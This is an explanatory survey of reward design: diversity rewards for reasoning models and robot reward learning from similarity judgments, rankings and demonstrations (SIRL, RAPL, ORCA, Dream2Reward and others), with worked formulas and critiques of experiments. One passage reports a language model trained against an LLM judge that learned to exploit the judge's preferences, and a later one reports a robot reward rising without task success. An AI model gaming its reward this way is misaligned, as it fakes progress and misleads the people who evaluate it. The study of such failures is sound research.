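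Where answers can be checked, a common safeguard is to reward only the distance between correct ones. *DSDR* (2026) does this for mathematics and limits the size of the bonus. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also rewards each correct text only for what it adds to the group's average distance. If correct texts A and B are 0.1 apart and C is 0.4 from each, the average is 0.3. Removing C lowers it to 0.1, so C earns 0.2. Removing A or B raises it to 0.4, so neither earns anything.

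### Different wording or a different strategy?

Correctness checks don't ensure that solutions differ in substance. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 17 people with engineering-related degrees whether the two correct solutions in each of 80 pairs used the same approach. Each pair received two labels, which agreed 80% of the time. Embedding distance often contradicted these judgments. A reworded solution could be further from the original than one that used a different approach.

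Lee and colleagues then used GPT-5.2, which matched 85% of the human labels, to count the approaches in 16 correct solutions to a problem.

| Training | Approaches, 3B model | Approaches, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| With embedding diversity | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| With word diversity | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| With equation diversity | 1.88 | 1.57 |

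None of the diversity rewards restored the original range, and on the larger model all three did worse than GRPO alone. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), which introduced the word and equation rewards, defended them by showing that methods scoring high on these measures also produced answers with less similar embeddings. But embeddings also depend on wording, so this agreement is weak evidence that the answers used different strategies.

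This comparison did not include DARLING, whose classifier at least learned from labels about strategy. But those labels came from a language model. When Lee and colleagues trained a model using a reward from a language model that judged whether approaches differed, the trained model learned to exploit the judge's preferences instead of finding more ways to solve the problems.

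## Robot movements: learning what matters before learning what is wanted

DARLING puts a learned measure of difference directly into the reward. SIRL, a robot-teaching method by Bobu and colleagues, uses similarity judgments one step earlier, to learn features. A reward model then uses those features to learn what a particular person wants.

### Features and weights

A reward for a movement x needs features, which measure what matters, and weights, which set how much each feature counts. In the simplest case

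R(x) = w₁ f₁(x) + w₂ f₂(x) + …

Suppose a robot is carrying a mug of coffee, f₁ is the mug's height above the table, and f₂ is its distance from a laptop. If the mug is full, its owner wants it far from the laptop, so w₂ is positive. If it holds a single espresso, the owner might want it close to the laptop to leave the rest of the table clear, so w₂ is negative. Both cases use the same features with different weights.

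A network that learns what matters and what is wanted at the same time from preference judgments can learn the wrong features. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If the large box is always red and the small one always blue, a reward model can predict every preference by rewarding red. Preference judgments also provide no information about features that the person doesn't currently care about. If ten users ignore the laptop, their answers don't train the network to represent it, and an eleventh user who does care about it has to teach the network from scratch.

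Bobu and colleagues argue that similarity questions avoid both problems. Two movements should seem alike if they match on every feature that matters, and different if they differ on even one, whatever the person wants at the time. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022), an earlier statement of the argument, argues that demonstrations teach a robot how to do a task but not what matters in it. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) adds that features are simpler than whole tasks and are shared by many of them, so teaching the features first should take less human effort overall.

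Other reward models also separate shared features from personal weights. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), all users share a large set of parameters that computes the features, and each user has only a short list of their own weights. SIRL differs in that people teach it the features by answering a separate kind of question.

### Two stages of training

SIRL works as follows:

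1. People see three movements at a time and pick the two that are most alike.
2. An encoder φ, which turns each movement into six numbers, trains on these answers.
3. The encoder's weights are then frozen. A user sees pairs of movements and says which of the two is better.
4. A small network R learns to predict that user's answers from φ(x), using the Bradley–Terry form.

A new user only has to go through the last two steps. Step 2 uses the symmetric triplet loss, which takes each of the two chosen movements as the reference in turn, because an embedding can satisfy the margin for one reference and violate it for the other. Suppose the margin is 1 and the embedding puts the chosen movements, P₁ and P₂, at 0 and 1 on a line and the third, N, at −0.5. With P₂ as the reference, the squared distance is 1 to P₁ and 2.25 to N, so the loss term is zero. With P₁ as the reference, the squared distance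 is 1 to P₂ but only 0.25 to N, so the loss term is 1 + 1 − 0.25 = 1.75.

### Simulated users

Bobu and colleagues first tested SIRL with a program in place of people. The program answered similarity questions by comparing the movements on four true features, and preference questions by summing those features with given weights.

| | Grid world | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a movement | 9 steps | 21 steps |
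| Numbers the encoder receives | 19 | 2,037 |
| True features | Distances from two obstacles and a laptop, angle of the hand | Height above the table, whether the hand is upright, distances from a laptop and a person |

They compared SIRL with four other ways of preparing the encoder:

- **One user's preferences:** the encoder learns from the preference judgments of a simulated user who gives all four features equal weight.
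- **Many users' preferences:** the same number of judgments comes from 10 or 50 simulated users with different weights.
- **Reconstruction:** the encoder learns to compress movements and rebuild them, without human input.
- **Random:** the encoder keeps its random starting weights.

The first two used as many preference questions as SIRL used similarity questions, between 100 and 1,000. Bobu and colleagues then tested how well a linear formula could recover the true features from each embedding. They also trained reward models for 20 new sets of weights, using 10 to 190 preference questions for each.

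With 1,000 similarity questions, SIRL gave the best results on both tests in both environments. In the grid world, 100 questions were enough, but on the arm they left SIRL's reward models performing at chance level. Training the encoder on reconstruction first helped the 100-question models on the arm only enough to match reconstruction alone, and it made SIRL worse there with 1,000 questions.

The failure occurred partly because SIRL freezes its encoder, so preference judgments can't correct a bad one. Freezing worked best for SIRL, but the other methods did better when the preference judgments could also change the encoder. In the preference test, the "random" method was therefore an ordinary reward model that learned everything from the new user's answers.

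The random encoder, which had no preparation, often outperformed encoders prepared with other users' preference judgments. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the prepared encoders had learned features that merely correlated with the preferences in the training data. Having little data per user may also have contributed. With 100 questions split among 50 users, each answered only two, and in the grid world the 50-user encoder recovered the true features less well than a random one.

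The comparison with the random encoder is unequal in human effort, because only SIRL needed people to answer questions before the new user arrived. Whether SIRL saves work overall depends on how many people use its encoder. For example, if 1,000 similarity questions spared each later user 50 preference questions, SIRL would reduce the total number of questions once more than 20 people had used it.

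### Ten people and a robot arm

For the user study, Bobu and colleagues recruited ten people aged 20 to 28 on a university campus, most of them with a technical background. They simplified the arm's task to two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop, and explained both to the participants. Each person answered 100 similarity questions about simulated movements, and the researchers trained one shared encoder on all 1,000 answers.

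Participants did not receive a preference to act on until this point. One scenario described smoke in the kitchen and an empty mug, so the robot should stay far from the table and close to the laptop. Each participant answered 100 preference questions, of which 70 trained a personal reward model and 30 tested it.

The shared encoder was about twice as good as a random one at predicting the two features (p < .0001). The gain in predicting preferences was smaller, though still statistically significant:

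| Preference judgments | Encoder trained on | F(1, 18) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the participants | All ten people | 6.02 | .0246 |
| From the participants | The nine other people | 4.75 | .0427 |
| Simulated | All ten people | 16.11 | < .001 |

These F values imply that the choice of encoder explains about 25% of the variation in accuracy in the first row, 21% in the second and 47% in the third. The difference between the first and third rows suggests that noise in people's preference judgments hid part of the benefit. Bobu and colleagues also blame the interface, which showed three-dimensional movements on a flat screen. Some participants found that two movements looked more or less alike depending on the viewing angle.

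The second row shows how well the features carry over to new people. Accuracy for people whose similarity answers were not used in training was almost the same as for the others, which supports collecting the answers from a crowd. But everyone had heard the same explanation of the same two features, so the result doesn't show that people would agree on what matters without that explanation.

### Is similarity independent of preference?

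SIRL's case for sharing one encoder rests on the claim that similarity judgments don't depend on what a person wants. The trouble that some participants had in trading one feature off against the other casts doubt on this. Consider three movements:

| Movement | Height above the table | Distance from the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 cm | 50 cm |
| B | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| C | 40 cm | 50 cm |

A is at the same height as B and the same distance from the laptop as C. A person choosing the two most alike has to decide whether 30 cm of height matters more than 30 cm of distance from the laptop. Someone worried about dropping the mug may well choose A and B, while someone worried about the laptop may choose A and C.

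Neither experiment could have detected such an effect. The simulated users calculated similarity with the same formula whatever their preferences, so their similarity answers could not depend on those preferences. The human participants answered the similarity questions before they received their preferences. A direct test would assign participants different preferences first and then check whether their similarity answers differ.

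Context can also shift these weights. Born and colleagues recount that in 1977 Amos Tversky rejected the idea of similarity as distance in a fixed space, partly because of these shifts and partly because people's judgments were asymmetric. In 1986 Robert Nosofsky showed that a spatial model can still fit people's judgments very well if each context stretches or shrinks its dimensions. If that holds for robot movements, people may use the same features across tasks even though the importance of each feature changes.

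The choice of examples can shift the weights too. *Perceived similarity as a window into representations of integrated sentence meaning* describes a set of sentences with fewer kinds of verb than noun. People may notice the verbs first and judge mainly by them, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the nouns don't matter. A badly balanced sample of robot movements could likewise make a feature seem unimportant when it isn't.

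SIRL can still work when people's similarity judgments depend moderately on their preferences. If people pay little attention to the laptop, the encoder will give laptop distance a small range, and a later reward model can compensate with a large weight. With only a few preference judgments, however, the reward model may miss a feature that barely affects the embedding.

Bobu and colleagues reply that the study caused part of the difficulty, because explaining the features beforehand "almost 'engineered'" how participants saw the task. They would prefer to test people who already live with a robot and have their own idea of what matters. They also argue that a similarity answer reflects the whole range of tasks a person has in mind, whereas a preference judgment reflects one. This is a weaker claim than saying that similarity answers are independent of tasks, because someone who has never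 imagined a robot near a laptop may not treat distance from the laptop as a feature.

### One feature at a time

If trade-offs make similarity questions hard, one option is to ask people to compare things in a single respect. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* does this for everyday objects by varying the instructions for the odd-one-out task, such as asking people to judge by appearance or by what the objects are for.

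Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, take a similar approach to robots. They show a person two situations and ask in which one the robot better respects a named feature, such as distance from the stove, or whether the two are equal. Distance matters a great deal when the stove is hot, but every distance is equally acceptable when it is off. A network learns from these answers to rescale the feature according to the situation. A reward model then learns how to weigh the rescaled features from ordinary preference judgments.

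In simulations, this method matched the accuracy of encoders pretrained on preferences while using a tenth as many preference questions. With 5 to 10 preference questions, it was up to 15% more accurate. Its lead was narrower when all three features depended on the situation than when only one did. The method was not compared with SIRL, and it needs someone to name the features first, which SIRL was meant to avoid.

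Twelve people then taught a simulated robot how far to keep a utensil from a person, depending on how sharp it was, and how far to stay from a stove, depending on how hot it was. Their ratings of the result improved with more questions but levelled off between 50 and 100 per feature. For distance from a person, six participants wanted roughly the same behaviour and the other six described five variations on it. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five each wanted something different. People can therefore agree that a feature matters but disagree about how it should change with the situation, which limits what one shared encoder can capture.

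*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) instead collects people's preferences between values of a single feature, as well as between whole items. Asking about features fails when people have no opinion about them. Someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size.

### Learning from what people choose to look at

Similarity questions are also a chore that users must finish before they can work on their real goal. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) takes its triplets from ordinary browsing instead. Twenty-five people designed signals for a small wheeled robot, choosing videos, sounds and head movements from lists of up to 100 options. The method splits each person's options into those they tried out on the robot and those they ignored. Each triplet has two options from one group and one from the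 other, and the encoder trains on these triplets with the same symmetric loss as SIRL.

Each person tried an average of 73 options, spending about 9 seconds on each. When asked directly which of three options they liked best, they took 27 seconds to answer. Nobody told the participants what to want, so the study avoided the problem Bobu and colleagues had with their own study.

Forty-two other people then ranked signals, and the researchers used the embeddings to predict their choices. For videos and sounds, the best embedding was trained on both browsing triplets and reconstruction. For head movements, it tied with browsing triplets alone and with a random encoder. With simple linear reward models, an embedding trained on browsing came first in 13 of 15 comparisons across signals and embedding sizes.

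The method cannot claim independence, because people try what interests them. It also treats ignored options as similar to each other, although a person may have skipped them for unrelated reasons. If someone tries 5 of 100 options, there are 950 possible triplets with two tried options and one ignored, and 22,325 with two ignored and one tried, so how the program samples them matters. The evaluation did not include similarity questions, so it remains unclear how much accuracy is lost in exchange for convenience.

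### Saying what matters in words

People can name a feature directly in language. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to mark which parts of a robot's surroundings are relevant to an instruction, so that the robot doesn't learn the wrong thing from a demonstration.

FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), keeps a list of features and edits it when a user objects to a movement. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can make three changes:

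1. It adds distance from the laptop as a feature.
2. It widens this to distance from any electronic device.
3. It removes features that now seem irrelevant, such as distance from a bowl.

Demonstrations then determine the weights. In a simulated task that needed all three kinds of edit, FLEX achieved 99% of the possible reward, where 0% is the worst movement and 100% is the best. A method that could only add features reached 69%, one that could only remove them 83%, and a language model that rewrote the list in a single step 78%. Twelve people who typed their own corrections rated FLEX better at understanding their intent than the methods that only added or only removed features.

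FLEX assumes, much as SIRL does, that a correction reveals which features matter but not how much. Its developers concede that this is false for "Stay *even further* away from the laptop", where the feature is already on the list and the user wants to change its weight. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared concerns but fails for unusual personal ones. In the study, participants again worked towards a preference the researchers had given them.

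Another approach is to collect the reason together with the preference. Hwang and colleagues turn a statement such as "the cube is larger" into a direction ψ in the embedding space and split each movement's embedding into two parts:

φ(x) = (φ(x) · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ + the rest

If φ(x) is (3, 4) and ψ is (1, 0), the part of φ(x) along ψ is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 4). Training makes the part along ψ explain the preference. In the stricter of two versions, training also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to the rewards of both movements, so that colour can't explain the choice.

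They trained the model on camera images in which the larger cube always had the same colour within each task, then tested it with the colours swapped. On the task of picking up the larger cube, with two tasks in training, an ordinary reward model chose correctly only 17% of the time, so it had learned to choose by colour instead of size. The stricter version with reasons reached 71%. In a separate test without images, the model reached 78% when a quarter of the preferences came with reasons, against 54% when none did. A program supplied all the preferences and reasons, and people's explanations would be less consistent. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise trains a robot's reward model on both preferences and reasons, covering concerns such as safety and smoothness.

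### Choosing which movements to show

Better questions can also reduce the work in SIRL's second stage, once an embedding exists. A common strategy is to choose the movements whose ranking would give the most information about the user's weights. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, point out that these are movements the robot currently predicts the user will like equally. As its estimate of the weights improves, the questions include more and more mediocre movements, and the user sees no progress. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, instead proposes movements near the best found so far, but these soon look too similar to rank reliably.

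Their method, CMA-ES-IG, draws many candidates from the region the evolutionary search favours, sorts them into clusters and shows the user the centre of each. The movements shown are therefore both promising and far apart in the embedding. The table shows how closely the estimated weights matched those of simulated users, averaged over 30 rankings of four movements. A perfect match would score 1.

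| Dimensions of the embedding | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative questions | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| CMA-ES | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

The new method was less accurate in small embeddings and more accurate in large ones. At all four sizes, it showed users better movements while it was learning. With 32 dimensions, it chose a question in about 5 milliseconds, while finding the most informative question took over 6 seconds. People who taught real robots to hand over objects and make expressive gestures also preferred it.

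CMA-ES-IG relies on distance in the embedding to predict whether people can tell two movements apart, and similarity judgments train the embedding to do this. It doesn't choose the similarity questions. Bobu and colleagues propose building the embedding in rounds and basing each round's questions on the current estimate of which features matter. They also suggest giving less weight to slow answers, because response times varied between triplets and may indicate which comparisons were hard.

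## Rewarding a robot for resembling a preferred video

RAPL, introduced in *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, October 2023), drops the separate reward model that SIRL trains on top of its encoder. It uses all the human feedback to train the encoder, then rewards the robot when its camera images are close, in the learned embedding, to a video of the task done the way the user likes. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, December 2024) extended the method to real robots.

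For example, a user may want a robot to pick up a bag of crisps by its edge so that the crisps stay whole. Squeezing the middle also lifts the bag, so a reward for lifting it doesn't distinguish between the two grips. A general-purpose image encoder may also give the two grips similar embeddings, because most of the picture is the same. RAPL's training should move these embeddings further apart.

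### Triplets that come from rankings

RAPL works as follows:

1. A person watches three videos of the robot and ranks them from best to worst. Call them A, B and C.
2. The program turns the ranking into a triplet judgment with the best video as the reference: B is more like A than C is.
3. An encoder that gives every frame 32 numbers trains on these triplets. Only its last layer changes, and the rest is a pretrained ResNet-18.
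4. The encoder's weights then stay fixed. Someone supplies videos of the task done well, and the robot learns by trial and error to produce similar ones.

Step 3 uses the probabilistic triplet model described earlier, except that D is now the distance between two whole videos.

"Similar" here means similar in value to the user, and nobody judges whether two videos look alike. If videos A, B and C are worth 10, 7 and 2, B is closer in value to A than C is. A ranking is enough to establish this because the reference, A, is the best of the three, so the lower-ranked of the other two is further from it. If B were the reference, the program would need information on whether 10 or 2 is closer to 7, which a ranking doesn't provide.

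### What another user could reuse

Ranking videos by preference avoids the trade-offs between features that troubled some of SIRL's participants, because a person only has to say which outcome is better. The answers also depend only on what that person cares about, so none of them teach the encoder irrelevant differences.

However, the encoder may lose whatever the user ignores. An embedding that only sorted videos by value would satisfy every triplet. The fitness triplets of Coiffard and colleagues have the same weakness. Suppose the first user cares only about how the robot grips a cup, and a second user cares about spills. If the encoder places videos with and without spills together, no preferred video from the second user can correct the reward.

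A second user who wants the opposite grip might only need to supply a different video, because the encoder already separates the two grips. But distances between videos that the first user disliked will be less reliable, because training always takes the best of three videos as the reference. Reusing the encoder therefore depends more on whether users care about the same features than on whether they agree about which videos are best. Tian and colleagues did not test this, and they leave feedback from several people to future work.

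Other methods represent differences between users explicitly. VPL, which *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses as a baseline, infers a hidden description of each user from that person's preference judgments and feeds it into a shared reward model. RAPL has no such description, so once its encoder is fixed, a user can influence the reward only by choosing videos.

### Matching two videos frame by frame

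The encoder places single frames, but D has to compare whole videos. RAPL uses optimal transport, which gives every frame in a video the same weight and finds the cheapest way to match the weights of one video to those of the other. For two videos of T frames each,

D = Σ c(t,u) · μ(t,u)

where c(t,u) is the distance between frame t of one video and frame u of the other, and μ(t,u) is the weight matched between them. The matched weights for each frame must add up to 1/T.

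Suppose a demonstration has two frames, one with a cup on a table and one with the cup on a shelf. The robot's attempt also has two frames, and the distances between frames are:

| | Demonstration: cup on table | Demonstration: cup on shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's first frame | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Robot's second frame | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Each frame has a weight of ½. Matching the frames in order gives a total of ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.2, while matching them crosswise gives ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.8. D is the smaller total, 0.2.

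The same plan gives a reward for every frame of the robot's video:

r(t) = −Σ c(t,u) · μ(t,u)

where the sum runs over the frames of the demonstration. The robot gets −0.05 for its first frame and −0.15 for its second, so the learning algorithm can locate the weaker part of the attempt. When there are several demonstrations, the program uses the one closest to the attempt.

Tian and colleagues add a term that favours spreading the weights out, which makes the plan much faster to compute. If this term had a strength of 0.2 in this example, about 95% of the weight would still follow the plan that is optimal without it.

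### The order of events

If the robot's video runs backwards, so that the robot takes the cup off the shelf, the two rows of the table swap places. The lowest transport cost is still 0.2, and the total reward is the same. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* that earlier work had mostly overlooked this.

If the encoder processes one frame at a time, two videos with the same frames in a different order have a distance of zero, however good the encoder is. RAPL can still learn preferences that are visible in single frames, such as gripping a bag by its edge, and all the preferences in its tests were largely of this kind.

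Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, propose a reward called ORCA that depends on order. It first turns each distance into a rough probability that the robot has reached the scene in a demonstration frame, P(t,u) = exp(−λ · c(t,u)). It then calculates how well the robot has covered the first u frames of the demonstration, in order, by time t:

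C(t,u) = max(C(t−1,u), C(t,u−1) · P(t,u))

The reward at time t is the coverage of all frames but the last, multiplied by the probability that the robot is now in the final scene. With λ = 2, the robot that puts the cup on the shelf receives a reward of 0.82 × 0.55 = 0.45 at the end of its attempt. The robot that takes it off receives 0.82 × 0.17 = 0.14.

Optimal transport also rewards the robot for keeping the demonstration's pace, since it gives every frame the same weight. Huey and colleagues tested this on ten simulated tasks with one demonstration each, and sped up most of the demonstrations by a factor of five to ten. Robots trained with ORCA earned on average 0.50 of the expert's return, compared with 0.04 for optimal transport and 0.11 for Fu and colleagues' version of it, which only matches frames at similar times.

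Huey and colleagues credit their optimal-transport baseline to RAPL's developers, but they ran it with a general-purpose image encoder and no preference training. Their result is evidence against optimal-transport matching when timing is misaligned, but it doesn't show how RAPL's tuned encoder would have performed.

### Simulated users and a simulated arm

In the original study, a program took the user's place and ranked videos by a known true reward. In the main task, a robot arm had to push two objects into a goal area, and the user wanted them to travel together. The true reward was

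R = −(distance of the farther object from the goal) − (distance between the objects)

If both objects are 20 cm from the goal and 5 cm apart, R is −0.25. If one has reached the goal and the other is still 40 cm away, R is −0.8. A reward for visual progress can wrongly score the second case higher, because delivering one object early makes the scene look more like the finished task.

The arm succeeded about 70% of the time when trained with the reward RAPL learned from 150 ranked triplets, roughly as often as with the true reward. None of the alternatives got much above 10%. One was an ordinary reward model that learned to score images directly from the same triplets. The others used optimal transport with encoders trained without preference judgments.

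The table shows the rank correlation between each learned reward and the true one over 100 videos. The second task added objects whose colours were irrelevant. In the third, a Kuka arm did the original task, although the training videos had shown only a Franka arm.

| Reward | Franka arm | Franka arm, distracting objects | Kuka arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
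| Optimal transport, four other encoders | −0.10 to 0.19 | −0.17 to 0.11 | −0.14 to 0.12 |

Success rates differed much more than correlations did. The reward with a correlation of 0.59 succeeded almost as often as the true reward, while the one with 0.38 almost always failed. Images of what the encoders responded to show that the ordinary reward model relied heavily on the robot arm and the background, whereas RAPL's encoder relied on the objects and the goal area. This may explain the difference in success, and also why RAPL's reward worked about as well as the true reward on the Kuka arm, where the alternatives barely succeeded.

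RAPL needed few triplets. Success fell from about 70% with 150 triplets to 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. One of the alternatives used the same kind of ResNet-18 network with optimal transport but no preference training, so it was in effect RAPL with no triplets, and its success rate was around 10% or less. The first 25 triplets therefore raised success from that level to 45%, and the next 125 added about 25 points.

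### Is the comparison even?

RAPL's reward also used ten expert demonstrations. The other optimal-transport rewards used the same demonstrations and formula but failed, which is good evidence that RAPL succeeded because of its preference-trained encoder.

The comparison with the ordinary reward model is less fair, because that model learned only from the rankings. A fairer test would also train it to prefer each demonstration to the poorer videos. Ten demonstrations and 90 poorer videos would supply 900 extra preference judgments without more work from the user. Tian and colleagues did double the ordinary model's rankings to 300, but more rankings of mediocre videos can't replace examples of success. The model improved slightly and remained well behind RAPL.

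A simpler simulated task also suggests that the demonstrations matter. The robot had to push an object to a goal without entering a forbidden area. It reached 70% success after 10 rounds of training with RAPL's reward but needed 100 with the true reward. Because the robot learned faster with RAPL's reward than with the true one, the advantage cannot come only from estimating the true reward more accurately. The demonstrations probably helped by giving the robot something to follow at every stage.

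Other features of the simulations made the problem easier than it would be in a home. Tian and colleagues selected the videos so that their true rewards were spread roughly evenly, which requires knowing the true reward in advance. Without it, a real user would often have to rank three poor attempts. The program also ranked videos consistently, and they leave noisy human answers to later work. The robot's controller received the exact positions of the objects, so only the reward depended on images.

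Preference training may not be worth the effort if the user only cares about finishing the task. In that case, RAPL trained on 150 rankings did about as well as a visual-progress reward trained on 500 demonstrations and no rankings.

### Twenty human rankings on a real robot

For the 2024 study, Tian and colleagues trained a real Franka arm on three tasks with human rankings. Trial and error on real hardware is slow, so they used the learned metric to label data instead:

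1. The arm learned each task from 100 demonstrations that included both good and bad ways of doing it.
2. The user ranked videos of the arm's attempts, giving 20 rankings per task, and RAPL trained its encoder on them.
3. RAPL's reward produced 200 more rankings without human help.
4. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used these synthetic rankings to adjust the controller. It makes the movements in the preferred videos more probable and those in the others less probable, relative to the original controller.

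This use of the metric is less demanding than using it directly as a reward. DPO only requires knowing which attempt is better, not by how much, so the scale of the distances doesn't matter. Because the set of ranked videos is fixed, the arm also can't search for new movements that exploit errors in the metric during training. Wrong synthetic rankings can still teach it the wrong behaviour.

The user wanted the arm to lift a cup by its handle, pick up a fork by its handle and put it gently into a bowl, and hold a bag of crisps by its edge. The table shows how often the user judged the arm's behaviour good in 15 trials per task.

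| Source of the rankings for DPO | Human rankings | Cup | Fork | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original controller) | 0 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| User's own rankings | 100 | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| RAPL | 20 | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Ordinary reward model | 20 | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Ordinary reward model | 60 | 70% | 40% | 40% |

RAPL averaged 67%, the same as DPO on the user's own rankings. With so few trials, differences of 10 or 20 points between the two methods could be due to chance. For instance, 12 successes in 15 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 93%. The gain over the original controller is clearer, averaging 40 points across the three tasks.

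The claimed fivefold reduction in human rankings compares RAPL's 20 with the 100 that the user made by hand, but Tian and colleagues did not report how DPO performs on 20, 40 or 60 of the user's own rankings. If 40 were enough for the same result, the reduction would be twofold. The ordinary reward model provides some further evidence of a reduction, since it averaged 50% even with three times as many human rankings as RAPL. A fivefold reduction would be useful because collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day.

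### Resembling a successful outcome

More recent robot rewards often use the same idea without human rankings. They measure how close the robot is to a successful state or a whole successful attempt. This can work when success is all that matters, but it can't capture a preference for one successful way of doing the task over another.

*SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a robot's failed attempts according to how closely they resemble its own successes. Each successful attempt gets a reward of 1. A failed attempt gets a reward between 0 and 1, which is higher when its embedding is closer to the nearest group of successful ones. The embeddings come from V-JEPA 2, an encoder trained on video without human similarity judgments. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, a controller that had seen one demonstration per task improved from 48.9% to 99.2% success.

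The choice of encoder mattered in these tests too. When Fei and colleagues replaced V-JEPA 2 with ImageBind, a general-purpose model, success levelled off at about 85%. They also reported large gains when they used the reward on five tasks with a real arm, but the arm learned from recorded attempts instead of practising with the reward.

In *GORDON*, Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026) reward a robot for approaching the average embedding of the final frames in its demonstrations. Their encoder receives a list of objects, excluding the robot, and the distances between them. They found that distance from this average alone was ambiguous near the end of a task, since a scene can closely resemble the goal without meeting it, so they added a bonus that the robot receives only when a separate classifier recognises success. In simulation, the full method, which also splits long tasks into stages,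 succeeded 74.4% of the time on four long tasks, about 35 percentage points more than the best learned alternative.

Averaging the embeddings of the final frames could fail if a task has several good endings. If a cup may stand at either end of a shelf, the average may correspond to neither position. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) avoids this by comparing an attempt with its nearest expert examples. It also embeds short stretches of movement instead of single states, so the order of events within each stretch can affect the reward.

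A state can also look successful although the robot reached it in the wrong way or is about to fail. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, therefore score changes instead of states. A model trained on successful videos predicts how the embedding should change over the next half second, and the main part of the reward is

cos(angle between the actual and predicted change) × exp(−|log(ratio of their sizes)|)

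A change in the right direction but half the predicted size scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and a change in the opposite direction scores below zero. A robot that stalls near the goal therefore stops receiving reward.

In simulation, robots trained with this reward almost always succeeded at closing a drawer and a microwave. Robo-Dopamine, a reward model that estimates progress, produced no successful controller for either task. On the microwave task, its reward rose without the robot succeeding, the same over-optimisation seen earlier with image metrics.

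The evidence from real recordings is weaker. Across 234 successful and 166 failed recordings, Dream2Reward ranked a success above a failure 95% of the time. But 200 of the successes were human demonstrations, while every failure came from a robot controller. A score that ranked human demonstrations above everything else and ordered the remaining recordings at random would have reached 93%. Zhang and colleagues also used the reward to train real robots on recorded data for four tabletop tasks, and report that it worked better than the alternatives.

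The closest proposal to a reward built from resources the robot already has is still largely untested. Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, suggest storing the final images of successful demonstrations and scoring each new attempt by

s = exp(−d/τ)

where d is the average squared distance to the nearest stored images and τ sets how quickly the score falls. The distances would come from the visual encoder that the robot's controller already uses, so nobody would have to train a separate reward model.

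Schaffer and colleagues have so far tested only the controller that this reward is meant to improve. After learning from 245 demonstrations, it put a small cube into a container in 28 of 50 trials. They have not yet tested whether the score can distinguish a cube in the container from one the gripper is still holding just above it. They want the score to classify at most 2% of failures as successes and at least 90% of successes correctly.
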